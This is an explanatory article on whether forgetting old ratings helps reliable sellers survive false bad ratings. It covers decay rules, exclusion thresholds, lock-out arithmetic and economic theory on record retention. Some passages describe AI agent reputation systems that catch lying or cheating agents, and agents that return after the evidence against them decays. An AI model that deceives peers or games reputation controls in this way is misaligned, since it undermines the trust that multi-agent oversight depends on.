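# Time-decaying reputation ratings: does forgetting old feedback keep reliable sellers in the market?

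## How a bad rating can drive out a reliable seller, and what forgetting is meant to do

A reputation system collects ratings of the people and firms trading in a market and shows the combined result to anyone considering dealing with them. Online marketplaces use such systems for their sellers, as do some networks of AI agents, programs that call on one another to carry out tasks. Many of these systems also forget old ratings, either by giving them less weight than new ones or by deleting them after a while. One hope is that forgetting will let a reliable seller recover from an undeserved bad rating instead of leaving the market.

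*A Reputation Revision Mechanism to Mitigate the Negative Effects of Misreported Ratings* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2015) describes a seller named Bob in this position. Bob ships an item and it arrives on time, but the buyer, Alice, doesn't see it, concludes that it is late and gives him a negative rating. Bob's reputation drops, and other buyers take the drop into account when deciding where to buy. Several days later, Alice discovers that her mother signed for the parcel and forgot to pass it on.

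Nobody knows how often this happens. Liu and colleagues found no data on it, though they point to sellers who complain of income lost to mistaken ratings. Alice's mistake is hard to detect because she is an honest buyer who slipped once, and most methods for catching unfair ratings search for ratings or raters that stand out from the usual pattern. If Bob already has 90 positive ratings and 10 negative ones, one more negative does not stand out. Liu and colleagues propose that the platform restore Bob's score and then inflate it until he has earned back roughly what he lost, but that works only if Alice finds her mistake and reports it. A good part of forgetting's appeal is that it needs no such report, since every rating fades whether or not anyone has found it to be wrong.

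### Two kinds of misleading bad rating

A *rating* is one participant's verdict on one transaction. A *reputation score* is the number or summary that a system computes from past ratings and shows about a participant. *Mathematical Modeling of Insurance Mechanisms for E-commerce Systems* (2015) describes an eBay-like system in which each rating is +1, 0 or −1 and the score is the sum of every rating the seller has ever received. A new seller in that system starts at zero, which is an example of a *prior*, the score or belief that applies to a participant with no record.

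Bob has received a *false negative rating*, a bad rating of a participant who is in fact reliable. Such ratings can come from error, bad luck or malice. Bad luck hurts most at the start. Ma, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) observe in *Balancing Producer Fairness and Efficiency via Prior-Weighted Rating System Design* that a new producer of good products may happen to get a low rating among its first few. As an example of malice, *Privacy-Enhanced Reputation-Feedback Methods to Reduce Feedback Extortion in Online Auctions* (2011) describes buyers who threaten a seller with negative feedback unless the seller rates them positively by a deadline.

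A *stale negative rating* is one that the seller deserved at the time but that no longer describes them. For example, the seller may have shipped late for a year and then hired help.

An outdated bad rating and a mistaken one look identical on a seller's profile, but forgetting affects them differently. When a seller has improved, dropping the old ratings makes the score more accurate. Bob has not changed, so his old good ratings are as informative as his new ones, and a system that forgets Alice's rating will in time forget those too. A long record may protect him best, because one mistaken rating hardly affects it. Forgetting keeps his record short, so a mistaken rating counts for a great deal, though not for long, and sooner or later another buyer will make the same kind of mistake. A forgetting rule may well correct for outdated ratings but do little about false ones. A platform that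 instead removes ratings on proof of error will help Bob but not the seller who improved, whose bad ratings were all correct.

The early argument for forgetting was that old feedback becomes less relevant. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) included forgetting in its scoring method because participants may change their behaviour over time. Gkorou, Vinkó and colleagues, computer scientists at Delft University of Technology, likewise object to complete histories because old information piles up and can hide what participants are doing now. Complete histories also take a lot of computation to process. These are good reasons to forget old feedback, but by themselves they give no reason to expect that forgetting will rescue Bob.

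Studies of agent networks often treat the problem as detecting bad agents, so a "positive" is an alarm. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), who built a reputation service for AI agents called Cairn, therefore use "false positive" to mean that the system flagged an honest agent as bad. A false negative rating, meaning an untrue bad rating, can cause a false positive in this sense. A "false negative" would be a bad agent that the system missed.

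### From a bad rating to exit

*Exit* means that a participant leaves the market, whether by choice, for lack of sales, or because the platform removes them. A bad rating can lead to exit in three ways.

Buyers may stop buying from a seller with a low score. Because ratings come from sales, the seller then also stops receiving the ratings that could correct the score. This trap is called *lock-out*. *The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) explains that few people want to deal with a partner who has a bad reputation, so even if that partner is honest, few find out. One bad event can then hurt a seller long after its cause has gone.

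Lock-out can be partial. Ma and colleagues simulated buyers who lean towards products with better ratings, and followed products of nearly the same quality from the top quarter of the market. With the system's prior at its ordinary strength, products that all of their first four buyers liked went on to win customers more than six times as often as products that only one of the first four liked, a difference due to luck. A hard rule can have a more drastic effect. In one of the simulations by Chard and colleagues, agents refused to use any peer whose score fell below a cut-off or had too little evidence behind it. Evidence about the excluded peers stopped arriving, and the detection of liars collapsed, though it had been almost perfect when agents chose their peers at random. The excluded peers were dishonest, but the same lack of new evidence would keep an honest peer excluded too.

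The platform may also remove the seller outright. The *exclusion threshold* is the score below which the platform removes a seller or buyers stop buying from them. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a design for a memory store that several AI agents share, sets the default threshold at 0.3. An agent whose trust score falls below that can no longer write to the store or delete from it. In the marketplace that Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2019) simulate in *A Reputation System for Marketplaces*, buyers consider only suppliers at or above the 40% mark. Forgetting a bad rating after a year comes too late for a seller whom the platform expels within a week, unless the platform lets expelled sellers back in.

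Finally, the seller may look ahead and quit. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as a form of capital, whose value is the future business it attracts. On that view, a bad rating destroys some of the capital, and if the seller could now earn more elsewhere, it makes sense to leave even while some buyers remain. The loss can be large. Ma and colleagues cite evidence from eBay linking a seller's first negative rating to a substantial drop in the seller's growth. In the extreme case modelled in Hörner's *Reputation and Competition* (2002), customers desert a firm after a single bad outcome, so it can expect no profit from staying. Good firms end up leaving because bad outcomes sometimes happen even to firms that make every effort.

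Some sellers with bad ratings stay in the market but stop trying. In Levine's model, a seller with a bad reputation may rationally decide that effort is not worthwhile because too few people would notice, while the same seller with a good reputation would work hard to keep it. The seller then deserves the bad reputation, whatever started it, so a rating that was false when Alice gave it may look accurate by the time a researcher checks it.

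### Ways of forgetting

*Decay* is any rule that gives old ratings less weight or deletes them. A lifetime total has no decay, so every rating a seller has received counts equally, and a bad one matters less only as newer ratings accumulate.

The simplest alternative is a *rolling window*, in which the system counts only a fixed number of the latest ratings, or only those from the last few months, and weights them equally. A bad rating has its full effect until it drops out of the window, and then it has none. A *forgetting factor* reduces the effect gradually. It is a number between 0 and 1 by which the system multiplies the weight of every old rating at each update. Jøsang and Ismail point out that with a factor of 1 the system forgets nothing, and with a factor of 0 it counts only the latest rating.

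Whether forgetting can help a seller who is locked out of the market depends on what makes the decay advance. Jøsang and Ismail use *count-based* decay, which discounts a rating according to how many others have come in since. If nobody buys from a seller, no new ratings come in and the old ones don't fade, so count-based decay cannot end a complete lock-out. *Clock-based* decay advances with calendar time. Cairn halves the weight of its evidence every three days, so an agent with no new evidence drifts back towards the prior. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a similar rule with a half-life of 30 days. Chard and colleagues found that bad agents caught by their system lost most of their traffic, returned to circulation as the evidence against them decayed, did business again, and were caught again. An honest agent with an undeserved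 bad score would have had the same second chance and could have used it to earn better ratings.

The value a score drifts toward also matters. It is neutral in the two clock-based systems just described, but Kolonin and colleagues made it a separate setting, which can be as low as zero. If this value is below the exclusion threshold, waiting does not help a locked-out seller. When Kolonin and colleagues raised it, their system treated honest participants considerably better but gave substantially worse protection against scammers.

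Some designs make recovery depend on conduct. *MiniRep* (2026) describes a method for combining the answers of several AI agents in a debate. An agent that behaves suspiciously loses influence and must make repeated good proposals to regain it, so a cheat cannot just wait out the penalty. But this requires that the agent can still make proposals, and a locked-out seller has no equivalent chance to show good conduct.

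Lastly, a platform may set a *retention period*, the time for which a record stays visible, which can differ for good and bad records. In *Memory and Markets*, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021) conclude that in markets where the average seller is poor, bad records should stay visible for longer than good ones, although the reverse might seem kinder.

### The trade-off

Forgetting lets a past mistake fade. It also lets the score react faster when a seller who used to be good begins to cheat, because old praise no longer outweighs recent complaints. But it leaves fewer ratings to average, so chance affects the score more, and it lets cheats stay in the market after their bad ratings have faded. It can also hurt reliable participants directly. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a paper on a protocol for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, warns that if decay is too aggressive, honest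 agents who participate less for a while lose the reputation they earned.

Economists distinguish two problems that a record of past conduct can ease. In *adverse selection*, buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones before buying. If buyers will pay only what an average seller is worth, the good ones may find the price too low and withdraw. In *moral hazard*, a seller able to deliver good quality may choose to cheat or shirk. A record discourages this because a seller who cheats loses future business, but the sooner buyers forget, the less business the seller loses.

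Forgetting affects both adverse selection and moral hazard. For adverse selection, *Market Screening with Limited Records* (Kaya and Roy, 2020) shows that longer records improve efficiency because the market needs to re-screen a seller less often, though record length also changes how tempting it is for a poor seller to imitate a good one. In Hörner's model of moral hazard, good firms make an effort because customers threaten to leave after one bad outcome, but when customers do leave, they also drive out good firms that were merely unlucky. Any leniency towards unlucky firms weakens that threat. Kolonin and colleagues found a similar conflict in their simulations, where settings that caught more scammers also led the system to misclassify some honest participants as bad, except in the healthiest markets.

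### Why the evidence can disagree

Several kinds of evidence help assess whether forgetting keeps reliable sellers in the market. Arithmetic shows how long a bad rating takes to fade and how much noise forgetting adds. Game-theoretic models include sellers and buyers who respond to the rule, and simulations track many of them at once. Laboratory experiments put real people in small artificial markets. Other evidence comes from the rules platforms use, data on which sellers leave online marketplaces, and episodes in which credit bureaus erased borrowers' bad records.

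Simulations, marketplace data and credit records may not agree, partly because they differ in what they can show about false ratings. In a simulation, the researcher decides who is honest and can count the honest participants who are driven out. On a real marketplace, nobody can see directly which ratings are false. A researcher can see that sellers with bad ratings leave, but some of those were bad sellers, whom the system is meant to remove. Credit records mostly record real defaults, so erasing them provides much better evidence about stale negatives than about false ones.

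Theorists disagree about which records should be forgotten. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo study sellers whose quality changes by itself, and find that when average quality is low, bad records should last and good ones should be erased quickly. They contrast this with Elul and Gottardi (2015), who argued for forgetting defaults and keeping successful repayments on record forever. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo attribute such differences to the fact that reputation models are about the effort people choose to make, whereas their own model is about the information each trade produces for later buyers.

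If a platform quietly deleted only Alice's rating, Bob would gain and hardly anyone would lose. If it deletes every old bad rating, however, buyers may come to trust a clean profile less, which may hurt sellers who never had a bad rating. *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* examines this kind of mass deletion for credit information used in lending. When the deleted information predicts costs, deletion reduces the losses from adverse selection for high-cost borrowers and increases them for low-cost ones, and the net effect on borrowing and welfare can be positive or negative.

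## The arithmetic of forgetting

Suppose a system records each good rating as 1 and each bad rating as 0. A seller's score is the weighted average of these numbers, so a score of 0.95 means 95% positive. Forgetting rules differ only in how much weight an old rating keeps. We can use these weights to calculate how far one bad rating lowers a score, and for how long.

### The cost of one bad rating

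The *lifetime average* is the sum of all ratings divided by their number. If a seller has n ratings, a bad next rating leaves the score 1/(n + 1) lower than a good one would. After k more ratings, the difference is 1/(n + k + 1). Bob has 90 good ratings and 10 bad ones, so Alice's mistake lowers his score by 1/101, or about one percentage point.

The *last-N average* is the sum of the latest N ratings divided by N. One bad rating lowers the average by 1/N until N further ratings have pushed it out of the window. With a window of 20, Alice's mistake lowers Bob's average by five percentage points until he has made 20 more sales.

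With a forgetting factor L, the system updates an exponentially weighted score after each sale:

new score = L × old score + (1 − L) × new rating

A bad rating immediately lowers a seller's score by 1 − L. Each later rating multiplies that loss by L, so after k of them the remaining loss is (1 − L)L^k. If L is 0.9, the false rating takes ten points off Bob's score at once. The loss then shrinks, but it stays larger than it would be under the lifetime average until he has received 24 more ratings.

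The loss in score from one bad rating, summed over all later sales, is exactly 1 for every window length and for every forgetting factor below 1. A window of 20 takes five points off twenty successive scores, and a window of 100 takes one point off a hundred. A shorter memory therefore concentrates the same total loss in fewer sales. Under a lifetime average the total has no upper limit, but it grows slowly, and Bob would need about 170 more sales for it to reach 1. If buyers responded in proportion to the score, window length would hardly matter to him, but it matters a great deal if there is an exclusion threshold, because a concentrated loss is more likely to take him below it.

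The *effective sample size* measures how much noise forgetting adds. It is the number of equally weighted ratings whose average would vary by chance as much as the score does. It equals N for a window and (1 + L)/(1 − L) for an exponentially weighted score. When L is 0.9, the effective sample size is 19, so the score stays about as noisy as an average of 19 ratings no matter how many sales the seller makes.

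### The beta reputation score

The formulas so far do not say what to show for a seller with no ratings. Jøsang and Ismail solve this by treating the score as an estimate of the chance that the next transaction will go well. The system starts from the belief that every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After r good ratings and s bad ones, the updated belief is what statisticians call a beta distribution, and its average is the score:

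score = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

A newcomer therefore has a score of 1/2, and a seller with seven good ratings and one bad has 8/10. To add forgetting, the system multiplies both r and s by L whenever a rating arrives and then adds 1 to the count that the new rating belongs to. The system needs to store only r and s, however long the seller's history.

In one of Jøsang and Ismail's examples, a participant receives 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the formula gives a score of 0.5. With L at 0.9, it gives 0.14, which reflects the participant's recent record much better.

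*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) shows how strongly the score reacts to one failure when the decay factor L is small. After five good ratings, the ordinary beta score is 0.86, and a single bad rating lowers it to 0.75. With L at 0.5, the five good ratings give a score of only 0.75, and the bad one lowers it to just under 0.5, about the same as the score for no record at all.

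Forgetting also limits how high a score can go. The decayed counts r and s can never add up to more than 1/(1 − L), which is 10 when L is 0.9. ElSalamouny and colleagues compare the resulting certainty to that of eight observations, although their own formula gives ten. Even a seller who has never had a bad rating therefore cannot score above 11/12, or 91.7%. If buyers insist on 95%, no seller can qualify unless the platform sets L above 0.944.

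The limit exists because the 1 and the 2 in the formula, which represent the prior, do not decay. Storj Labs (2022) avoids this limit in its code for rating the nodes of its storage network by including the starting values in the counts, so that they decay too. A node with an unbroken run of successes can therefore approach a perfect score.

### A reliable seller and a poor one

In this example, a reliable seller gets 2% bad ratings, a poor one gets 10%, and buyers avoid anyone below 95% positive. We assume for now that ratings are independent and that a few buyers remain even below the threshold, so ratings keep arriving. With a window of 20 ratings, one bad rating leaves a seller at exactly 95%, so it takes two to fall below. With a window of 100, it takes six. The first two comparisons below use the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of bad ratings in a window.

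| | Window of 20 | Window of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time the reliable seller is below 95% | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Share of time the poor seller is below 95% | 61% | 94% |
| How often the reliable seller drops below | once in about 190 sales | once in about 1,500 sales |
| Average length of each such spell | 12 sales | 23 sales |
| Sales until a seller who turns poor first drops below | about 22 | about 60 |

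As its supporters hope, the short window halves the length of each wrongful penalty. But it also makes wrongful penalties nearly eight times as frequent, so the reliable seller spends four times as much time below the threshold. The poor seller is above the threshold 39% of the time instead of 6%.

In return, a seller who turns poor falls below the threshold sooner with the short window. The last comparison in the table assumes that the seller starts with no bad ratings in the window. With the short window, the first bad rating comes after ten sales on average, and it takes about twelve more until two fall close enough together. With the long window, the seller needs six bad ratings, which takes 60 sales on average, or slightly longer if the first has dropped out by then. If the long window already held two bad ratings, as is typical for a reliable seller, it would take about 40 sales, provided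 those two were still in the window.

These figures are sensitive to the exact rule. If buyers required more than 95% instead of at least 95%, a single bad rating in the short window would exclude a seller, and the reliable one would be excluded a third of the time. How the score discounts old ratings also matters. An exponentially weighted score with L at 0.9 has nearly the same effective sample size as the window of 20, but it weights the newest ratings so heavily that any bad one among the last seven puts the seller below 95%. The reliable seller is then below the threshold at least 13% of the time.

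The choice of rule makes little difference for newcomers, because they have no old ratings to forget. Under the lifetime average or either window, one bad rating among a seller's first 19 puts the score below 95%, and this happens to 32% of reliable sellers. A platform can protect reliable newcomers by hiding a seller's score until it has enough ratings, or by giving the prior more weight.

### Sales or calendar time

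Everything above assumes that the seller keeps selling. If a seller has a perfect record and an exponentially weighted score with L at 0.9, one bad rating lowers the score to 90%. Six good ratings would then raise it to 94.7%, and a seventh to 95.2%. But if buyers return only once the score reaches 95%, the seller never gets those seven ratings, and the score stays at 90% under count-based decay.

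Suppose that ratings decay by count and that sales stop completely as soon as a seller falls below 95%. The first wrongful penalty is then permanent, so a short window no longer helps reliable sellers recover faster and only shuts them out sooner. Starting from a spotless window of 20, the reliable seller makes about 207 sales on average before being shut out. With a window of 100, the average is more than 1,400.

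Clock-based decay does not always change a seller's score. As time passes, the weights of good and bad ratings in a weighted average without a prior shrink by the same proportion, so the average stays the same. A seller at 90% who gets no new ratings for a year is still at 90%. With a twelve-month window, the score does change, because a bad rating eventually falls outside the window. By then the good ratings that came before it have dropped out too, and if nobody has bought since, the seller has no record left.

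With a prior, the score does move. If the prior is a and carries the weight of W ratings, the score is

(r + W × a)/(r + s + W)

The ordinary beta score has a = 1/2 and W = 2. A seller with decayed counts of nine good ratings and one bad therefore scores 83%. If sales stop, the score falls to 79% once both counts have halved and then approaches 50%, moving further from the 95% threshold. If a were 96% instead, the same seller would start at 91% and rise, but would take more than four and a half half-lives to reach 95%. At a half-life of 30 days, that is about 140 days without sales, which many businesses could not survive.

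Sellers can therefore be readmitted quickly only if the prior is well above the threshold, and every newcomer gets the same prior. Jøsang and Ismail point out that a dishonest participant can erase bad feedback by changing names, and a high prior makes doing so more rewarding.

Under some clock-based rules, reputation has no neutral value to return to. *Towards dynamic interaction-based reputation models* (Melnikov, Mazzara and colleagues, 2018) describes a model for question-and-answer sites in which reputation is a running total of contributions. The system multiplies the total by the forgetting factor once for every period since the user's previous contribution, so an inactive user's reputation falls towards zero. This suits a site meant to reward activity. In a market with an exclusion threshold, it would penalise excluded sellers for an absence that the exclusion caused.

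Clock-based decay also treats small sellers differently from large ones. With a half-life of 30 days, the decayed ratings of a seller with one sale a day add up to the weight of about 44 fresh ratings. For a seller with one sale a week, they add up to less than 7, so chance affects the score much more and one false rating does more harm. Count-based decay gives established sellers the same effective sample size whatever their volume, but a bad rating stays in a slow seller's score for far longer.

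### How much weight old ratings deserve

For a seller whose quality never changes, ElSalamouny and colleagues write that "discounting the past is clearly not the right thing to do". For other cases, they quote a rule of thumb that sets L to 1 − 1/m when behaviour stays roughly constant over m observations. This gives the decayed ratings a total weight of m, but the rule doesn't include a method for finding m.

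They then worked out the average error of the decayed beta score for participants who switch between hidden states. Their example has four states, in which a transaction succeeds with probability 1, 0.7, 0.3 or 0. At each step the participant stays in the same state with some probability and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random. When the participant was more likely to move than to stay, the error was smallest with L close to 1, because recent ratings are poor evidence about someone who has probably changed again since, and the long-run average predicts better. The best L was also close to 1 when the participant never moved. Forgetting helped when participants changed state only seldom, but even then the error depended heavily on the choice of L.

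Most sellers probably drift more gradually than this. Suppose quality takes a small random step between one rating and the next, and each rating equals the current quality plus random noise. Let q be the variance of the step divided by the variance of the noise. After a long history, the best weight for the newest rating is

1 − L = (√(q² + 4q) − q)/2

When q is small, this is close to √q, which is the typical step size divided by the typical noise size. It is therefore best to forget faster when sellers change faster, and more slowly when ratings are noisier. If q is zero, as it is for Bob, L is 1.

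Dai, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, estimated both quantities for restaurants on the review site Yelp. They used 134,730 reviews of 4,101 restaurants in Seattle, written between October 2004 and February 2010. They inferred quality from the pattern of the ratings because they had no direct measure of it. Lasting changes in quality make reviews close together in time resemble each other more than reviews far apart, whereas noise affects each review separately. Their model also allowed for some reviewers being harsher or more accurate than others, and for reviewers being influenced by earlier reviews. They then computed an adjusted average that gives more weight to recent and more precise reviews.

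The noise in a single review had a standard deviation of 0.92 to 0.98 stars, compared with about 0.12 or 0.13 stars for the quarterly change in a restaurant's quality. Dai and colleagues put the yearly change at about half a star, but they add the four quarterly steps as if they all went in the same direction. If the steps are independent, the yearly change is about a quarter of a star. With these estimates, and without the corrections for individual reviewers, the formula above gives an L of about 0.92 for a restaurant with one review a month. With ten reviews a month, L is about 0.975 because quality has less time to change between reviews. A single forgetting factor for all sellers therefore discounts old reviews too quickly for some and too slowly for others.

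By the end of the data, Yelp's simple average differed from the adjusted one by more than 0.15 stars for 19% to 41% of restaurants, and by more than 0.25 stars for 5% to 19%. The ranges are wide because a restaurant's ratings tended to fall over time, and it is unclear from the data whether the food got worse or later reviewers were harsher. The gap between the two averages also grew as reviews accumulated. In a simulation where quality drifted, the adjusted average's error settled at 0.2 to 0.4 stars, while the simple average's error kept growing and could reach a full star after 60 reviews.

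This is good evidence that old ratings should count for less when quality drifts, but it does not support deleting them. Dai and colleagues also tried averages of the last 6, 12 and 18 months, and these were further from the adjusted average than the simple average was. The typical restaurant received about one review a month, so a short window discarded most of the information about it. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the adjusted average is the team's own estimate and not an independent measure of quality.

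They also simulated something close to Alice's mistake. A restaurant whose true quality was three stars received a stray rating of 1.5 as its fifth review. The adjusted average fell further than the simple average, then recovered faster. The faster recovery may make up for the deeper fall if the restaurant keeps its customers. But the simulated restaurant kept receiving reviews whatever its score, and the Yelp data did not include people who saw a poor rating and ate elsewhere.

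### The hot stove effect

Those missing customers bias what everyone else learns. Jerker Denrell and James March described this problem in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001) and called it the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one.

The effect can arise even when buyers are unprejudiced and reason correctly. A buyer who tries several sellers and returns only to those who did well will order again from a poor seller whose first order happened to go well, and will soon discover the mistake. But the buyer won't return to a good seller whose first order happened to go badly, so that mistake is never corrected. As a result, buyers on average think worse of sellers than they deserve, and sellers with variable results are hurt most.

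A reputation system changes the effect in two ways. When buyers rely on their own experience, Bob loses one customer through Alice's mistake and the others keep buying. A shared score passes her mistake on to all of them, and if it lowers his score below their threshold, they all stop buying. But a shared score also combines far more experience than any one buyer has, so a single mistake is less likely to have that effect. This benefit depends on a large effective sample size, which forgetting reduces.

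Denrell and March found that the bias weakens when people adapt more slowly or remember less reliably. With a reputation score, these two remedies can conflict, because a low forgetting factor discards old feedback faster but also makes the score adapt faster. One bad experience is then more likely to end the sampling. Forgetting helps when it continues after buyers have stopped sampling and leads them to try again, as clock-based decay with a high prior does.

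The other remedy is to ensure that some buyers keep trying a seller whatever its score. If one in twenty of a seller's usual buyers still bought despite a low score, the seller would get the seven good ratings needed to raise its score from 90% back to 95%, but this would take as long as 140 sales used to. Whether the seller can stay in business that long depends on its costs and savings, which no scoring formula includes.

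## Theory: when sellers' quality changes, permanent records can empty a market

Deleting old bad ratings is one way to get buyers to try an avoided seller again. In *Memory and Markets*, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo prove that some markets cannot last without it. If the average seller's quality is low and sellers' quality changes over time, trade eventually stops on a platform that keeps every rating forever. The bad ratings in their proof were all correct when buyers left them, so the result gives much less reason to expect that deletion would help a seller like Bob.

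### The model

The market has a large, fixed population of sellers, each either good or bad. Each seller's quality resets at random moments, on average φ times a year. A change of management, a new product or a shift in buyers' tastes could cause this. After a reset, the seller is good with probability μ, whatever they were before, so a share μ of all sellers is good at any time.

Each seller gets an average of m chances to sell per year. A good product is worth θ to the buyer and a bad one is worth nothing, and either costs the seller 1. Buyers cannot see quality before they buy. They compete, so the price equals the product's expected value, which is θ times the chance that the seller is good. The seller won't accept less than 1, so a sale happens only if that chance is at least 1/θ. This minimum is the exclusion threshold, which here comes from the buyers' own calculations. After each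 sale the buyer learns the quality and leaves an accurate rating. In the basic version, sellers care only about the profit on the current sale.

For example, suppose 40% of sellers are good (μ = 0.4), buyers want at least a 50% chance of a good product (θ = 2), quality resets every ten years on average (φ = 0.1), and sellers get about one chance to sell a year (m = 1).

### Why permanent records end trade

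Suppose buyers can see every rating that anyone has ever left. A bad rating proves that the seller was bad on that day. As time passes, a reset becomes more likely, so the chance that the seller is good again rises. If the latest rating was bad and is τ years old, the chance is

μ × (1 − e^(−φτ))

In the example, this is 25% after ten years and 38% after thirty. It approaches but never reaches 40%, the figure for an average seller, as the bad rating becomes less informative. Buyers will therefore never pay more than μθ = 0.8, which is less than the product's cost of 1. One bad rating keeps the seller out of the market permanently, even though buyers reason correctly and know that old ratings mean little.

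Every good seller eventually turns bad, makes a sale before anyone notices, and receives a bad rating. Sellers locked out this way never return, so the number of active sellers shrinks towards zero. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo show that the market empties whenever μθ is below 1, even if buyers start out knowing exactly who is good. In the example, half of the initially good sellers lose all their buyers within about 13 years, and 95% do within about 53. The locked-out sellers' quality keeps resetting, and eventually 40% of them are good. New sellers would not revive the market, because a newcomer is also good with probability μ, so the expected value of buying from one is below the cost.

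Trade continues under permanent records if μθ is above 1. With μ at 0.6 and the other numbers unchanged, buyers return to a seller about 18 years after a bad rating, even if the rating is never deleted. Deleting it earlier is still better, and the formula below for the best policy gives a retention period of about five years.

### How long to keep a bad record

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo find that no platform policy does better than hiding the ratings and recommending every seller whose chance of being good is above some threshold z. Because that chance rises steadily as a bad rating ages, deleting bad ratings at the right age lets the same sellers trade.

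The threshold must be high enough for the recommended sellers to be worth buying from on average. Let g be the share of them who are good. For each recommended seller, resets turn a net φ(g − μ) good sellers bad every year. Bad sales remove m(1 − g) sellers a year, and in a steady market equally many return, each of them good with probability z. The losses and gains of good sellers balance when φ(g − μ) = m(1 − g)z, so

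g = (μφ + mz)/(φ + mz)

Buyers will cover the cost if θg is at least 1. The lowest threshold that achieves this is

lowest z = (φ/m) × (1 − μθ)/(θ − 1)

A bad rating should disappear when the seller's chance of being good has climbed back to z, which takes

T = (1/φ) × ln(μ/(μ − z))

In the example, the lowest z is 0.02 and T is about half a year. With this retention period, trade continues but creates no surplus, because the average product is worth exactly what it costs. If the lowest z is μ or more, no policy can keep the market open, because sellers change too fast or sell too rarely for ratings to be useful.

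The threshold that creates the most surplus solves

ln(μ/(μ − z)) = [z + (φ/m) × (zθ − 1)/(θ − 1)]/(μ − z)

In the example, z is about 0.198 and the best retention period is about 6.9 years. A seller whose record has just disappeared is then only 20% likely to be good, so the product is worth 0.40 on average and costs 1. The buyer loses 0.60 on average, but the purchase produces a new rating, from which later buyers can learn whether the seller has recovered. A buyer who knew the seller's history would not accept that loss to help strangers, so the platform has to hide the history.

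The formulas for the steady market also give the results for other retention periods. Surplus is what the products are worth minus what they cost, per seller per year. It would be 0.40 if everyone always knew which sellers were good.

| Retention of bad ratings | Sellers able to sell | Share of these who are good | Share of all good sellers able to sell | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 80% | 50% | 99% | 0 |
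| 3 years | 53% | 71% | 94% | 0.22 |
| 6.9 years | 42% | 80% | 84% | 0.25 |
| 20 years | 27% | 87% | 59% | 0.20 |
| 50 years | 14% | 88% | 31% | 0.11 |

The policy that is best for the market as a whole still locks out 16% of good sellers at any given time. A three-year policy would lock out only 6% and still yield 87% of the highest possible surplus.

The best retention period lengthens to 9.7 years if only half of all buyers leave a rating, and no retention period works if 5% or fewer do. This could matter in practice, since Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo remark that sometimes only a few percent of buyers leave feedback. If quality resets twice as often, the best period shortens to 4.8 years. Adverse selection makes trade harder to sustain. If a good product costs 1.2 to supply while a bad one still costs 1, the minimum retention period rises from half a year to about 1.3 years. If the good product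 costs more than 1.76, good sellers will not trade under any policy.

Sellers in this model live forever and have no expenses while they wait. Few real businesses could survive nearly seven years without customers, so deleting old ratings may keep a market open even if the locked-out seller goes out of business. If every locked-out seller opened a new account instead of waiting, bad ratings would keep nobody out and the market would close again.

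### Why deletion works where down-weighting does not

Buyers in the model already discount old bad ratings by the right amount. A platform that shows a score giving old ratings less weight only does this calculation for them, so the seller stays out of the market.

Deletion works because buyers can't tell restored sellers from others. Suppose the platform in the example deletes bad ratings after 6.9 years and never shows good ones. A restored seller then has a blank record, as does every seller with a recent good sale. Among sellers with blank records, 80% are good, so buyers pay 1.60 to any of them, including the restored seller, who has only a 20% chance of being good. The restored seller's next sale shows whether they have recovered.

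This lowers the offers to sellers who have just earned a good rating. Buyers would offer them 2 if they could see that rating, but offer 1.60 without it.

A coarse enough score can have the same effect as deleting old ratings. For example, a platform could give every seller above the threshold the same badge and show nothing else. But if buyers can tell from the score which sellers have an old bad rating, they will keep avoiding those sellers.

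### Why good records must go sooner than bad ones

Buyers will try a seller with a blank record only if enough such sellers are good. Keeping bad ratings for a long time helps because it keeps bad sellers out of this group, but keeping good ratings for a long time takes out good sellers, whose visible ratings set them apart.

In the example, with bad ratings kept for 6.9 years, the platform can show good ratings for at most about 1.6 years. If it showed them for two years, only 44% of sellers with blank records would be good. Their products would be worth 0.87 on average and nobody would buy them. Restored sellers would then get no new ratings, and the market would empty as it does under permanent records. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo prove that whenever μθ is below 1, a market can last only if good records disappear sooner than bad ones.

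Good records also have a stronger effect than bad ones for each year they stay visible. A bad rating stops sales and then expires, while a good rating brings sales that lead to more good ratings. A good seller can therefore stay out of the blank group for much longer than the retention period.

An earlier version of the theory, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2014), in *Memory and Screening*, has a simple formula for the difference. There the sellers are borrowers who never change: good ones always repay and bad ones always default. If each gets a chance to borrow m times a year, a borrower with a blank record must promise to repay, for every 1 borrowed,

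1 + ((1 − μ)/μ) × e^(m × T_good)/(1 + m × T_bad)

where T_good and T_bad are the retention periods for repayments and defaults. T_bad enters in a straight line and T_good as an exponent. With μ = 0.4, one chance a year, five years of bad records and no good ones, the promised repayment is 1.25. Two years of good records raise it to 2.85, and the credit bureau would have to keep defaults for about 43 years to bring it back down.

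Because borrowers in this version never change, the best policy is to keep defaults on record for as long as possible. In this theory, then, the only reason to delete a bad record is that the seller may have changed since.

Leaving deletion to individual requests would therefore work badly. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo point out that people would ask to erase only their bad records. They also suggest that eBay should at least have considered different periods for good and bad ratings when it switched in 2008 to a score based on the past year's feedback.

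### Patient sellers, effort and profit

In the basic model, sellers are short-sighted and the platform cares about everyone's welfare. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo relax these assumptions one at a time, and the main results still hold, but under narrower conditions.

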